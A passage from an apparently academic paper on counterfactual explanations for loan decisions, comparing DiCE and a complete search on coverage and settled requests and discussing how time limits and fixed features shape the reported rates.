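| DiCE | 57.3% | 26.5% | 0% | 15.2% |
| DiCE with both checks | 15.2% | 100% | 22.3% | 37.5% |
| Complete search | 77.7% | 100% | 22.3% | 100% |

DiCE's coverage falls when the lender adds the checks, although the lender now settles more than twice as many requests. The complete search still leaves 22.3% of people without a counterfactual, so it fails success as the axiom defines it, but each of those people can get a proof and a sufficient reason instead.

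The rates are hard to interpret without the conditions behind them. A longer time limit can raise coverage, so the 9.6% of requests that went unanswered should be reported with the 30-second limit that Kostrzewa and Zięba set. The limits on what people can change matter even more. By declaring more features fixed, a lender can prove for more people that no explanation exists. It can then still settle every request while offering fewer people a way to get a loan.
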